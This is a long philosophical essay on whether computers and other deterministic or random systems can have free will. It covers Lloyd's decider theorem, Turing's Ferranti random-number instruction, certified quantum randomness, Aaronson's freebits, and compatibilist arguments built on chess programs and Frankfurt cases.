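A deterministic system can be hard to predict for reasons other than chaos. Someone with an exact copy of a program's starting bits may still have no quicker way to learn the result than to run it. The doubling map does have a shortcut, because anyone can find step 40 directly by deleting the first 40 binary digits of the starting value. But the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that decisions in general allow no such shortcut.

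Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, treats a "decider" as a program that answers yes or no to a question, or runs forever without answering. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including how a person or a dog decides. His first result is that no method can predict what every decider will answer. Such a method would also reveal whether each decider answers at all, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever finish (the halting problem).

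Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory. For a machine with finitely many states the problem is solvable in principle, since one can run the machine until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. Lloyd grants that such proofs may not apply to real deciders, so he gives a second argument with a time limit, based on a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

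1. Number all the deciders and all the questions. Each decider has T steps in which to answer, and silence after that counts as no.
2. Suppose that a general predictor can work out, within T steps, how any decider will answer any question.
3. Use it to build a contrary decider. Given question k, this program predicts how decider k will answer question k, and gives the opposite answer.
4. The contrary decider is itself on the list, with some number g. On question g, it must give the opposite of its own answer to question g, which is impossible.

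So any general method of prediction must sometimes take more than T steps. The contrary decider works like the box that lights the red lamp when it receives the prediction "green". Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that tries to predict itself, and concludes that simulating itself is less efficient than deciding.

The proof shows less than Lloyd sometimes claims. He writes that "you can't short cut the decision making process", but the theorem rules out only a method that is always quicker for every decider and every question. It allows shortcuts in particular cases. Lloyd himself describes studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and feeling that he could order anything, while his wife knew he would have the half plate of chile rellenos, as always. The theorem is also about the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a faster computer could simulate a decider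 and finish first. If a decider's freedom depended on nobody else knowing the answer in time, such a computer would remove it.

Lloyd thinks that his results explain why people believe they have free will, and that some machines could believe it for the same reason. His "Turing test" asks a decider whether it makes decisions, whether a computer could simulate its reasoning, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe it is free. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. A phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it allocates memory to many programs, including itself, and has to run its algorithms to learn what it will decide. Lloyd adds that the system need not be conscious.

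He leaves the philosophical question open. Compatibilists can regard his results as justifying "a central feature of free will", while incompatibilists can take them to explain the illusion of free will. An incompatibilist would be right to read them this way, because the theorem applies even if the past fixes every decision. The theorem also applies to deciders that use random numbers, so it cannot distinguish agents that satisfy premise 1 from those that do not.

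Compatibilists have less reason to accept Lloyd's description. An honest official may know before anyone offers her a bribe that she will refuse it, and most compatibilists would consider her refusal no less free. Not knowing the outcome isn't enough for freedom either, since a program searching for a large prime may have no quicker way to find out which number it will reach than to run the search.

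The account is incomplete even as an explanation of the feeling of freedom. Lloyd offers no experiment showing that people feel free because they cannot predict themselves. Someone adding a long column of figures does not know the total until she has finished, but she does not feel free to choose it. When she makes a decision, she also believes that the outcome depends on what she wants, and wants are not part of Lloyd's theorem.

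## Turing's random-number instruction and its quantum successors

Undetermined events can enter a computation through stray particles, but engineers can also build a source of randomness into the machine. They did so in the Ferranti Mark 1, one of the first computers on sale. According to the University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1*, the first production model reached the university in February 1951, and its new instructions included a random number generator.

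Alan Turing, who wrote the programmers' manual for the Ferranti Mark I, asked for its random-number generator. When a program reached the instruction /W, the machine put twenty random binary digits into the accumulator, the register where it did its arithmetic. McKay (1999), passing on information from the historian Simon Lavington, traces the digits to electron noise in a thermionic diode, a valve whose current fluctuates slightly because electrons leave its heated filament at irregular moments. Our Computer Heritage's *Instruction set for the Ferranti Mark I computer* (2024) lists 5.8 milliseconds for twenty digits, about six times as long as most other instructions took.

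Turing explained in *Miscellaneous special functions*, the manual's section on this instruction, that a program using /W abandons the principle that each state of the machine determines the next. He suggested trying it on a problem in which a man in New York tosses a coin twice at every street intersection to choose one of four directions. The programmer wants to know how likely the man is to return to his starting point before he has walked twenty blocks. One /W instruction supplies the tosses for ten intersections, so two are enough for a whole walk. The program can repeat the walk thousands of times and count how often the man gets back.

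Anthony Ralston, who tested the generator as a student in 1953, found that it produced slightly too many 1s. He removed the bias by comparing two random numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they agreed. If 52% of the original digits are 1s and the digits are independent, two digits differ with probability 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.4992, so the new digit is 1 almost exactly half the time.

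Programmers had a more serious complaint. The historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, quoted in *Computers, Randomness, and Alan Turing* (Petzold, 2007), wrote that debugging was difficult because runs were not repeatable, and that the instruction fell into disuse. Ferranti left it out of the next version of the machine. Libertarians want agents to have the same property that made debugging difficult. A faulty program restarted from the same state might do something else, just as the businesswoman might choose differently if God replayed her morning.

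### What Turing thought randomness was for

A few months before the Ferranti machine arrived, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) described a "digital computer with a random element", whose instructions can include throwing a die or an electronic equivalent. Turing noted that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, but added "though I would not use this phrase myself". He also noted that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because basing its choices on the digits of π has a similar effect.

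This means that nobody can show that a machine meets the condition in premise 1 just by watching it. But it does not refute premise 1, which concerns whether the past fixes a choice, not whether anyone can tell. The digits of π could not have been different, whereas the throw of an electronic die perhaps could have been.

Turing's reason for adding a random element was practical. Suppose a machine has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It can try the numbers in order or at random. The random method may try the same number twice, but it needs no record of what it has tried, and it avoids working through a long stretch with no solutions. Turing thought of learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies a teacher. Since many kinds of behaviour would probably do, he expected random search to work better than systematic search, as it does in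 evolution.

Turing returned to free will in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio. He said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the behaviour of a programmed computer is completely determined. He suggested that the feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that people may really have free will but their behaviour does not reveal it. In the second case, a machine that imitates people perfectly is still a "mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities. He did not mention the compatibilist view that people have free will and determinism does not rule it out.

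Turing said that whichever of his alternatives was correct, a machine that imitates a brain must *appear* to have free will. He suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but added that this was unnecessary because designers can easily make a machine that looks random to anyone who does not know how it works. He also said that the random element would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

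Elsewhere in the talk, Turing treated indeterminism as a possible obstacle to his argument that a computer could imitate a brain. The argument assumed that one could in principle calculate what the brain would do, and he acknowledged that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this because of quantum indeterminacy. A random element partly answers Eddington. A computer that has one still cannot predict which of two undetermined things a particular brain will do, but it can do each with the right probability.

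### From noise on a chip to certified bits

Ferranti dropped the random-number instruction, but current Intel and AMD processors have one, called RDRAND. In Intel's design, the chip repeatedly forces two inverters connected in a loop to a voltage between those for 0 and 1, a state that other parts of the chip are designed to avoid. Thermal noise tips the inverters one way or the other, and the loop amplifies the difference into a definite bit. The chip uses these bits to seed a pseudo-random generator, which it reseeds often. A program therefore receives numbers computed deterministically from a seed that the chip's stored bits do not determine.

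Other generators use a quantum event directly. A common design sends single photons, the particles of light, at a half-silvered mirror. A detector behind the mirror records a 1 if the photon passes through, and a second detector records a 0 if it bounces off.

A buyer cannot verify a random-number generator just by inspecting its output, because a dishonest manufacturer could have filled it with pseudo-random numbers that pass every statistical test. UT Austin's *Researchers Achieve Quantum Computing Milestone, Realizing Certified Randomness* gives the related example of an adversary who takes over a hardware generator and uses it to crack codes. Physicists have found two ways to certify randomness without trusting the device.

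The first uses a Bell test. Two stations each receive one particle of an entangled pair, which quantum mechanics describes by a joint state. In each round, each station receives a setting, 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. The stations win the round if their outputs match, unless both settings are 1, in which case the outputs must differ.

Suppose the past has fixed what each station will answer to each setting. Call the first station's answers a₀ and a₁ and the second's b₀ and b₁. To win every round, the stations need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the fourth. Fixed answers can therefore win for at most three of the four combinations of settings, or 75% of the rounds if the combinations are equally common. With entangled particles, the stations can win about 85%. A score above 75% shows that the answers were not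 all fixed in advance, provided that neither station's setting could influence the other's answer and that the settings were independent of the particles.

Early experiments produced few certified random bits. The review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) reports that Pironio and colleagues certified about 42 bits in 2010 from entangled ytterbium ions. In a stricter experiment, Bierhorst and colleagues placed the measuring stations 187 metres apart, which light takes about 0.6 microseconds to cross. They ran 55 million trials in roughly ten minutes and extracted 1,024 bits, or about one for every 54,000 trials. Methods that make some assumptions about the device are much faster, and one that assumes a limit on the energy of the signals has reached 145.5 million bits per second.

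The theoretical limits are far higher. *Maximal global device-independent randomness from projective measurements in every dimension* (2026) proves that standard quantum measurements can in principle certify 2 log₂ d bits of randomness from a pair of particles with d levels each, the maximum possible. For the simplest particles, which have two levels, this is two bits per pair.

The second method needs only one device, a quantum computer. Dreiling, Erickson and colleagues, in *Certified randomness using a trapped ion quantum processor*, demonstrated it in 2025 on a 56-qubit machine made by Quantinuum. (A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit.) The procedure is roughly this:

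1. The client uses a small amount of secret randomness to generate many circuits, each a list of quantum operations, and sends them to the quantum computer.
2. The quantum computer runs each circuit once and returns a string of 56 bits within a couple of seconds.
3. The client selects some of the circuits and calculates on a supercomputer how probable each returned string was.
4. If the strings score well enough and arrived quickly enough, the client accepts them.

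The score works because such a circuit makes some strings more probable than others. For n qubits, one can calculate it by averaging 2ⁿ × p over the checked strings, where p is the probability that an ideal quantum computer would return that string. Strings picked uniformly at random score 1 on average, and an ideal quantum computer scores about 2. To score high without running the circuit, a cheat would have to calculate which strings are probable. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Quantum computing experiment realizes verifiably random number* (2025) puts the time for this at over 100 seconds on four supercomputers, compared with 2 seconds on the quantum computer. The experiment certified 71,313 bits of entropy, which measures how hard the output is to guess. Scientific American's *Quantum Randomness Could Create a Spoof-Proof Internet* reports that the checking took 18 hours of supercomputer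 time.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised the experiment's protocol with Shih-Han Hung. The experiment was new in certifying its randomness. In *On the JPMC/Quantinuum certified quantum randomness demo*, Aaronson points out that anyone who trusts their own equipment has been able to get quantum randomness for generations, by putting a Geiger counter next to some radioactive material.

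### What certification assumes

Bell-based methods assume that the separated devices do not communicate during the test, as *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) notes. The quantum-computer method instead assumes that no classical computer can simulate the circuits quickly. According to *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025), the client in the experiment checked 5% of the circuits, and the analysis covers only a fairly limited range of ways to cheat.

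*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) is more critical. It argues that when evidence for a quantum computer's superiority is extrapolated from small circuits, an adversary could fake that evidence by simulating the small circuits classically, and that the quality of larger circuits may be worse than the extrapolation suggests. The objection is weaker where the client checks large circuits directly, but the certificate is still only as reliable as the evidence that simulation is slow.

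Mathematicians have removed some of these assumptions in idealized settings. *Tight Query Lower Bounds for Quantum Sampling* (2026) proves, without relying on unproven assumptions about computational difficulty, that a device with a high enough expected score must produce n − O(log n) bits of randomness from n qubits, or nearly one bit per qubit. The proof requires a truly random challenge instead of one generated from a short seed, and it concerns the expected score of a single run, whereas an actual client sees only the scores of a limited number of samples.

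None of this establishes the irreducible randomness that premise 1 requires. A certificate gives reason to believe that no adversary could have predicted the bits, but whether the past fixed them depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Three interpretations imply that the past did fix them, or that the question is misleading.

In Bohm's theory, particles always have exact positions, and these positions, together with a wave that guides the particles, determine every result. The theory can account for a score of 85% because the setting at one station instantly affects the particle at the other. Nobody can find out the positions precisely enough to predict the results, so the bits are just as useful for cryptography. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch. Observers in each branch see a string of bits they could not have predicted,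 but the universe as a whole had only one possible future.

Superdeterminists reject the assumption that the settings are independent of the particles. They hold that the particles and the equipment share a past that fixes both. The proof that fixed answers win at most 75% then fails, because the past could ensure that a pair of particles is rarely measured with the combination of settings for which its answers are wrong. Most physicists dislike this idea because one could explain away almost any experiment the same way. For example, one could say that a drug trial succeeded only because the patients who got the drug were already going to recover. Physicists often call the assumption that superdeterminists reject "free choice", but it requires only that the settings are not correlated with the particles. A mechanical device can choose the settings, so the assumption does not require anyone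 to have free will.

Premise 2 depends on the same choice of interpretation of quantum mechanics, so no interpretation gives a reason to prefer a brain to a chip. If a quantum event in a neuron is irreducibly random, so is a photon's path at a half-silvered mirror. A defender of the original argument can still say that the two events play different roles, but not that only one is undetermined.

### Hadley's tea-drinking automaton

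Computers without a noise source also receive unpredictable data from outside. The last digits of a reading from a robot's camera depend on how many photons reached each part of the sensor, and a program can act on those digits. On standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, the robot's next state then depends partly on events that the past, including the robot's own earlier state, did not determine.

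Mark Hadley, a physicist at the University of Warwick, separates these possibilities with an imaginary fairground machine in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, first posted in 2005 and later revised. When someone inserts a coin, a clockwork figure pours a cup of tea and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. Hadley makes the mechanism behind this decision more elaborate in stages.

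| What controls the decision | What observers need in order to predict it | Does the past fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the figure always drinks | One or two coins | Yes |
| Two cogs, so that it drinks on every second coin and every seventh, but not every fourteenth | Patience, or a look at the cogs | Yes |
| Ten cogs with ten positions each, giving ten billion internal states | The design and the present position of every cog | Yes |
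| A list of random numbers cut into a wheel | A look at the wheel | Yes |
| A clock, which makes the figure drink if the coin drops at an even number of nanoseconds | The exact time at which the coin drops | Only if it fixes when the coin drops |
| A quantum source | Nothing would be enough on collapse interpretations | Not on those interpretations |

The first three additions make prediction harder but leave the future just as fixed. With the list of random numbers, the decisions have all the statistical properties of chance, even though someone cut every one of them into the wheel beforehand.

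The clock makes the machine sensitive to whatever determines when the coin drops, including the customer's nervous system. If undetermined events in her brain affect when she lets go, they also affect whether the figure drinks. But the indeterminism is in her brain. Given the figure's internal state and everything that reaches it from outside, only one decision is possible, so the single-agent version of the consequence argument still applies to the figure, as it does to the robot with the camera.

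Only the quantum source leaves more than one decision open given the figure's internal state and input, so it meets the condition in premise 1. But the figure has no more reason to drink than before, and most people would say it is no closer to free will.

Hadley concludes that no conceivable test could distinguish an undetermined agent from a sufficiently complicated deterministic one by its decisions, since an engineer could record the output of a quantum source and cut it into a wheel. That is right if the test examines only decisions, but someone could look inside the agent and find a radioactive source instead of a wheel, much as neuroscientists hope to learn how brains produce their variability. A person who accepts premise 1 can also admit that free will may be hard to detect.

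His other conclusion concerns two-stage models. A radioactive source connected to a simple processor that responds to its clicks has a random first stage and a deterministic second stage, but nobody thinks that a Geiger counter has free will. This is a good objection to the view that the two stages are sufficient. Defenders of such models can reply that the first stage has to supply *considerations*, which a Geiger counter does not have, and that the second has to weigh them. They still have to say what is required besides the two stages, and most of that has little to do with randomness.

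Hadley's own suggestion is to give an agent a further goal, "independence", which it satisfies by responding to challenges. Imagine an agent that decides whether to take a second biscuit by weighing its hunger against wanting to seem polite. If someone asks whether it had to take the biscuit, the weights shift and it leaves the next one. Similarly, an agent that always signs its name with its right hand will use its left if someone challenges it to. Hadley believes that this captures what people mean when they say that they could do otherwise, and every part of it can be deterministic. An incompatibilist will answer that the challenge is a new input, so the agent has shown only that it acts differently in different circumstances.

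### Briegel's projective simulation

The physicist Hans Briegel also thinks that a noise source alone is worthless. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), he says that a computer with a deterministic program is the slave of that program, and that adding random steps only makes it "the slave of a random program", a phrase he credits to Sandu Popescu. Briegel proposes putting the randomness in the agent's memory, using a scheme called projective simulation that he had developed with Gemma De las Cuevas.

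The agent's memory is a network of *clips*, which are short fragments of experience such as seeing an obstacle or turning left. A decision goes like this:

1. Something the agent perceives activates a related clip.
2. That clip activates one of its neighbours, with a certain probability for each. The activity wanders through the network in this way and reassembles pieces of the agent's past in a new order.
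3. In the fuller version of the scheme, the agent also varies and combines clips at random, which can produce episodes that never happened.
4. When the activity reaches a clip with a certain feature, that clip may trigger an action. Otherwise the walk continues.
5. The agent or its environment evaluates the action, and the result changes the connections. Steps that led to a reward become more probable.

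In the simplest version, each connection has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all the connections leaving the clip. Suppose a robot's clip for "box in the doorway" leads to "go left" and "go right" with a weight of 1 each. The robot goes each way with probability 1/2. If going left earns a reward that adds 1 to that connection's weight, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The robot is now more likely to repeat what worked, but it still sometimes tries the other way.

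Briegel argues that randomness has a different function here than in an arbitrary algorithm. Randomly changing the connections in a logic circuit will probably make it compute something useless. Random changes in the clip network produce variations on the agent's experiences, which it tries out in memory before acting. The agent still draws on its past but no longer has to repeat it. Briegel calls this self-generated choice and concludes that people could in principle build free robots even if human freedom turned out to be an illusion. He does not claim to explain human freedom or conscious choice.

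Briegel's proposal improves on the Geiger counter because its random events supply possibilities relevant to what the agent is doing. It also shows that a digital computer with a hardware noise source could satisfy the two-stage model, though this would not be enough for Balaguer or Kane. However, it is unclear why Briegel needs *quantum* randomness, which he calls the safeguard that ensures true indeterminism. Dennett's challenge to Doyle applies too, since an agent using pseudo-random numbers would explore and learn equally well.

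### Aaronson's freebits

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson explores the view that ordinary chance contributes nothing to freedom. A radioactive atom is unpredictable, but a physicist knows the exact probability of its decay, and something that follows known probabilities seems to him as mechanical as clockwork. He therefore considers a stronger kind of unpredictability, which he calls Knightian freedom after the economist Frank Knight. An agent has it if outsiders cannot work out reliable probabilities for what it will do.

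Digital computers lack Knightian freedom because people can copy them. To predict what a program will do, someone can copy its memory, give the copy the same input and watch. If the program uses a quantum noise source, they can run the copy many times to estimate the probability of each output, so adding such a source doesn't give the computer Knightian freedom.

No machine can copy an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn |0⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩, and |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so if the original qubit were in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine would produce (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. This is an entangled pair, not two independent copies of the original. If a person's choices depend on unknown quantum states in the brain, nobody could predict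 those choices by making an exact copy of the person.

This is not yet enough for Knightian freedom, since physicists might know how the states arose and could then calculate the probabilities. Aaronson therefore imagines *freebits*, qubits whose states date back to the beginning of the universe and have left no record since. Light left over from the early universe might carry them. When they reach a brain, they could influence its ion channels, and chaotic activity might amplify the effect. Aaronson also considers the idea that a choice helps determine the freebit's earlier state, instead of the other way round. This resembles Prisco's exercise with the cellular automaton, in which he flipped a bit and then ran the program backwards to find a past consistent with the change.

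Aaronson raises the "gerbil objection" to his own picture. Suppose freebits affect how a gerbil moves, and an engineer uses its movements as the random source for a computer. The computer would now be unpredictable in the required sense, but it seems absurd that a gerbil could make it free. Aaronson replies that the program and the gerbil can be cleanly separated. One could copy the program and replace the gerbil with an ordinary random number generator, and nothing important about the program would change. In a brain, there may be no such boundary between the part that thinks and the part that is unpredictable.

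He calls this a picture "of which I myself remain skeptical", and he does not claim that Knightian freedom is the whole of free will, much of which he thinks may lie outside science. The picture also depends on facts that nobody has established. It would be wrong if the brain's digital-like activity contained everything relevant to a choice, because neuroscientists could then in principle copy that activity and calculate the probabilities. It would also be wrong if the early universe did not leave enough unrecorded qubits, or if those qubits could not affect neurons.

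Even if those facts turned out favourably, one might wonder why copying matters so much. Suppose a woman learns that a scanner has recorded her brain perfectly and that a laboratory can now calculate the probability of each thing she might do. She has lost some privacy, but she still acts for the same reasons as before, and it is hard to see how the scan has reduced her control over her choices.

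### Free will as a property of quantum states

Federico Faggin, who led the design of Intel's first microprocessor, and Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano, a physicist at the University of Pavia, propose in *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020) that conscious experience is what it is like for a system to be in a pure quantum state. A pure state is one that the system's own quantum description specifies completely. They think this explains why experience is private, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring n qubits yields at most n ordinary bits, far fewer than it takes to describe the state. Anyone can copy and read the bits in a digital computer, so on this view those bits are not conscious.

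When such a state changes, quantum mechanics often allows several outcomes and gives only a probability for each. Faggin and D'Ariano interpret the outcome that occurs as the system's free choice, which looks random to an outside observer but is an act of will from the inside. On their account, a classical computer running a fixed program never makes such a choice, even if it behaves exactly as a free agent would.

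The obvious objection is that Faggin and D'Ariano have renamed chance without explaining how it becomes control. Suppose quantum mechanics gives one outcome a probability of 70%. If the system is in the same state a thousand times, it will "choose" that outcome about 700 times. If it did so much more or less often, quantum mechanics would be wrong. Faggin and D'Ariano can reply that the probabilities describe the system's inclinations and leave each choice up to it, as a person's habits do. But people's choices depend on their reasons, and nothing in the mathematics makes quantum outcomes depend on reasons. Their account would apply equally to a photon at a half-silvered mirror, and if the photon's path is a free choice, the account has not identified what a businesswoman can do that a random number generator cannot.

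## A chess program that could have castled: the compatibilist reply

Compatibilists think an agent can control its choices whether or not undetermined events contribute to them. Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett argued for this in a 2002 paper, using an example that Dennett repeated in *Freedom Evolves* (2003). Two chess programs play each other repeatedly on an ordinary computer. Their games differ because both programs sometimes use pseudo-random numbers, but the computer calculates those numbers by rule. If someone switches the computer off and restarts it from cold, the programs play "exactly the same variegated series of games" (quoted from the paper in The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*).

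Suppose that one program loses a game that castling, a move that protects the king, would have saved. However many times the computer replays the series of games from the beginning, the program reaches the same position with the same pseudo-random numbers and again fails to castle. An incompatibilist may conclude that the program could not have castled.

Taylor and Dennett think exact replay is the wrong test, because on a deterministic machine it gives the same answer about every move a program did not make. Imagine that the losing program considered castling and rejected it only because a pseudo-random number ended its search one move too early, while the author of another program forgot to include castling at all. In exact replays, neither ever castles. Now let each program play on from the same position a thousand times, with a different seed or a slight shift of an irrelevant pawn each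 time. The first might castle in 400 of these games, while the second would never castle. The varied games reveal a difference in what the two programs can do, which a programmer would need to know about to improve them.

In a weaker sense of "could", a chess program could also make any move that the rules allow. Even a fully determined program has options in this sense, but a program whose author forgot to include castling "could" still castle, because the move is legal. Taylor and Dennett's test measures something closer to ability.

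### How much to vary the circumstances

*Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a revised version of the paper, states the test in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete history of the universe. Taylor and Dennett use a deliberately simple model in which each world is a function that assigns 1 to every place and moment where there is matter and 0 to the rest. Saying that something could have happened means that it does happen in at least one world in some set X, so whether the claim is true depends on which worlds X contains.

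Taylor and Dennett take their main example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were". Whether he could have depends on X, the set of possible worlds we consider. If determinism is true and X contains only worlds identical to the actual one just before the putt, Austin misses in all of them. If X is very large, it includes worlds in which years of lessons have made a hopeless golfer into a champion, so even a hopeless golfer could have holed it. Taylor and Dennett choose worlds that are very similar to the actual one but not identical. For the chess program, X would include games with a different seed but exclude games in which someone has rewritten the program.

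Austin also said that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have holed the putt. No later putt would repeat the first one exactly, so his evidence would come from slightly different conditions. Evidence of what a machine can do also comes from such conditions. Dennett's example is a steamship that is travelling at 20 knots but can do 25. Nobody tests this by returning the ship to its exact earlier state, because it would do 20 again.

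Taylor and Dennett apply similar reasoning to causes. They distinguish causal *sufficiency*, where the effect follows in every similar world that contains the cause, from causal *necessity*, where the effect does not occur without the cause. In a deterministic machine, the state at start-up is sufficient for every later move. But someone who asks why one program usually beats the other wants to know what the result depended on. If the winner would have lost most of its games with a shallower search, its deeper search explains its wins, even though the start-up state fixed every result.

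The computer could use a Geiger counter instead of pseudo-random numbers, but Taylor and Dennett claim that indeterminism "adds nothing in the way of worthwhile possibilities, opportunities, or competences". The program that castled in about 400 of 1,000 varied games would still castle in about 400, and the program without castling would still be unable to castle. The Information Philosopher objects that the computer would no longer produce the same series of games after every cold start. That is true, and an incompatibilist will say that this is the difference that matters. Taylor and Dennett can admit the difference and still deny that the program has gained any ability worth having.

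The chess example is meant to show only that "it could have done otherwise" can be true of a deterministic system, not that a chess program has free will. Dennett required much more for free will, which he described in an interview, Cashin-Garbutt's *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, as "the moral competence of an autonomous agent". List also denies that a chess computer has free will, because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next explains its moves equally well without mentioning choice.

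### Steward and Fodor on the varied test

In *Determinism and Inevitability*, Helen Steward (2006) thinks that the varied test may miss what worries people. She points out that someone who fears determinism wants to know what they could have done in the actual situation, not in a slightly different one. Dennett needs to give such a person a reason to stop worrying about the actual situation, and Steward does not think he does.

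Steward makes the same complaint about a related argument in Dennett's *Freedom Evolves*. Dennett describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, in which some patterns survive by deflecting or destroying others that would have damaged them. He reasons that if these patterns avoid harm, then some things in a deterministic world are avoidable, so not everything is inevitable. Steward replies that "inevitable" is as ambiguous as "possible". Outcomes in the Game of Life are inevitable given the exact starting grid, but not if one allows small changes to it.

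Steward also doubts that possible worlds can capture what "could" means. Suppose a duck quacked just as Austin struck the ball. We can imagine worlds in which the duck stays quiet. If Austin holes the putt in all of them, he *would* have holed it without the quack, and if he holes it in some, he *might* have. Neither result shows that he *can* putt, since a complete beginner might also get lucky. Asking whether he could have holed it in those other worlds only repeats the original question. She concludes that when we say "Austin could have holed the putt", we attribute to him an ability that he had in the actual world.

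Her point applies to the chess programs. A program that picks legal moves at random would castle in some of the varied games, but it has no skill at castling when its king is in danger. So the varied games are better understood as evidence of an ability than as what constitutes it. This correction leaves most of Taylor and Dennett's case intact, because a deterministic program can have abilities it does not use. Steward, however, rejects Dennett's view that a scientifically respectable account of free will has to be compatibilist.

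An incompatibilist can accept all this and distinguish two kinds of ability. A pianist locked in a room without a piano still has the general ability to play, but she can't play now. The losing program had the general ability to castle, but the consequence argument concerns whether it could have exercised that ability at that moment. Compatibilists reply that the pianist lacks a piano, whereas only the program's own evaluation of the position kept it from castling. The two sides disagree about whether determinism, like the missing piano, takes away the ability to act at that moment.

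The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Dennett had conceded too much. Dennett allows that his view may be "only terminologically different" from that of a hard determinist, who denies free will but accepts something rather like it. In *Why would Mother Nature bother*, in the London Review of Books, Fodor replies that what Dennett calls being free would then be what the hard determinist calls being determined, which would be little comfort to anyone who wanted more. But this objection concerns the word "free", and it does not erase the difference between the program that can castle and the one that cannot.

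### "Would have, if she had chosen to"

An older compatibilist account defines ability with a conditional. According to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), when we say that a person could have acted otherwise, one thing we may mean is that she would have done so if she had chosen to. This can be true in a deterministic world. The businesswoman who stopped to help would have gone on to her meeting if she had chosen to, whereas a woman trapped in a lift would have stayed there whatever she chose.

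Keith Lehrer gave the standard counterexample in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of round red sweets. He has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to choose one. If he chose one, he would take it, since there's nothing wrong with his arm, yet he is unable to take one. A chess program could have the same problem if its code for castling worked but an error gave castling the lowest possible score in every position, so that the program never selected it.

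A defender of the analysis might add that the agent must also have been able to *choose* otherwise. But if that means she would have chosen otherwise had she chosen to choose otherwise, the same question arises about the further choice. Some later compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin, treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. Taylor and Dennett's test also handles Lehrer's case better than Moore's conditional, because small changes to the circumstances would not get him to take a sweet, or the faulty program to castle.

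The conditional analysis implies that the consequence argument fails, but where it fails depends on what "no choice about" means. If the businesswoman had gone on to her meeting in a deterministic world, either the past would have been different or the actual laws would not all have held. David Lewis preferred the second option in a 1981 paper. He argued that she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken, and that this is a much weaker ability than being able to break a law. On van Inwagen's revised definition, her ability to go on to the meeting is enough to make one of his premises false, either the fixity of the past or the fixity of the laws. If "no choice about p" means only that nobody can *make* p false, both premises are true. But then rule β fails, because it leads from these true premises to the false conclusion that the businesswoman could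 not have made it false that she stopped.

### Frankfurt's watchdog

Harry Frankfurt tried to show in 1969 that responsibility does not require alternatives. In his example, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and has a way of controlling Jones's decisions. Black would prefer not to interfere, so he will make Jones decide to perform the action only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to perform it on his own, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

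A programmer could build this case with a watchdog program that runs an exact copy of the chess program, with the same seed, one move ahead. If the copy makes any move other than castling, the watchdog replaces the original program's move with castling. The copy castles because its king is exposed, so the watchdog leaves the original alone, and the original castles for the same reason. Because the watchdog does not intervene, its presence does not make the move any less the program's own.

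According to Information Philosopher, Kane objected to such cases in 1985. If a choice is undetermined, the controller cannot know what it will be until the agent has made it. By then it is too late to interfere, and if he interferes earlier, he is the one responsible. If an earlier sign reliably shows what the agent will choose, the example assumes determinism, which incompatibilists think rules out responsibility. The watchdog illustrates both halves of the objection. It works on a deterministic program, but it may fail on one that draws on a quantum source, because that program may choose differently from its copy.

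Alfred Mele and David Robb responded in 1998 with a case in which the controller needs no sign of what the agent will decide. The controller starts a deterministic process in the agent's brain that will produce the decision at a set time unless the agent has by then reached it through his own undetermined deliberation. The agent does reach it himself, and the controller's process has no effect. Incompatibilists dispute whether the agent lacked every relevant alternative, since his own deliberation could still have gone the other way.

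List, also a compatibilist, disagrees with Frankfurt. He thinks Luther did have an alternative when he said he could do no other, though taking it would have meant abandoning his values. List holds that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, but that this ability belongs to the level at which we describe a system as an agent.

### Responding to reasons

If alternatives are unnecessary, something else must distinguish Jones from a sleepwalker. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose guidance control. An agent has it when the action comes from a process, such as ordinary deliberation, that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The process must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. It must also be able to act on them. They take this to require at least one possible situation in which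 the same process leads the agent to do otherwise because there is sufficient reason to.

To apply this to Jones, we set Black aside and ask how Jones's own deliberation would respond to different reasons. If he would have decided against the action on learning that it would injure a child, his deliberation responds to reasons, even though Black would have stopped him from acting on them. A man with a compulsion would do the same thing whatever he learned.

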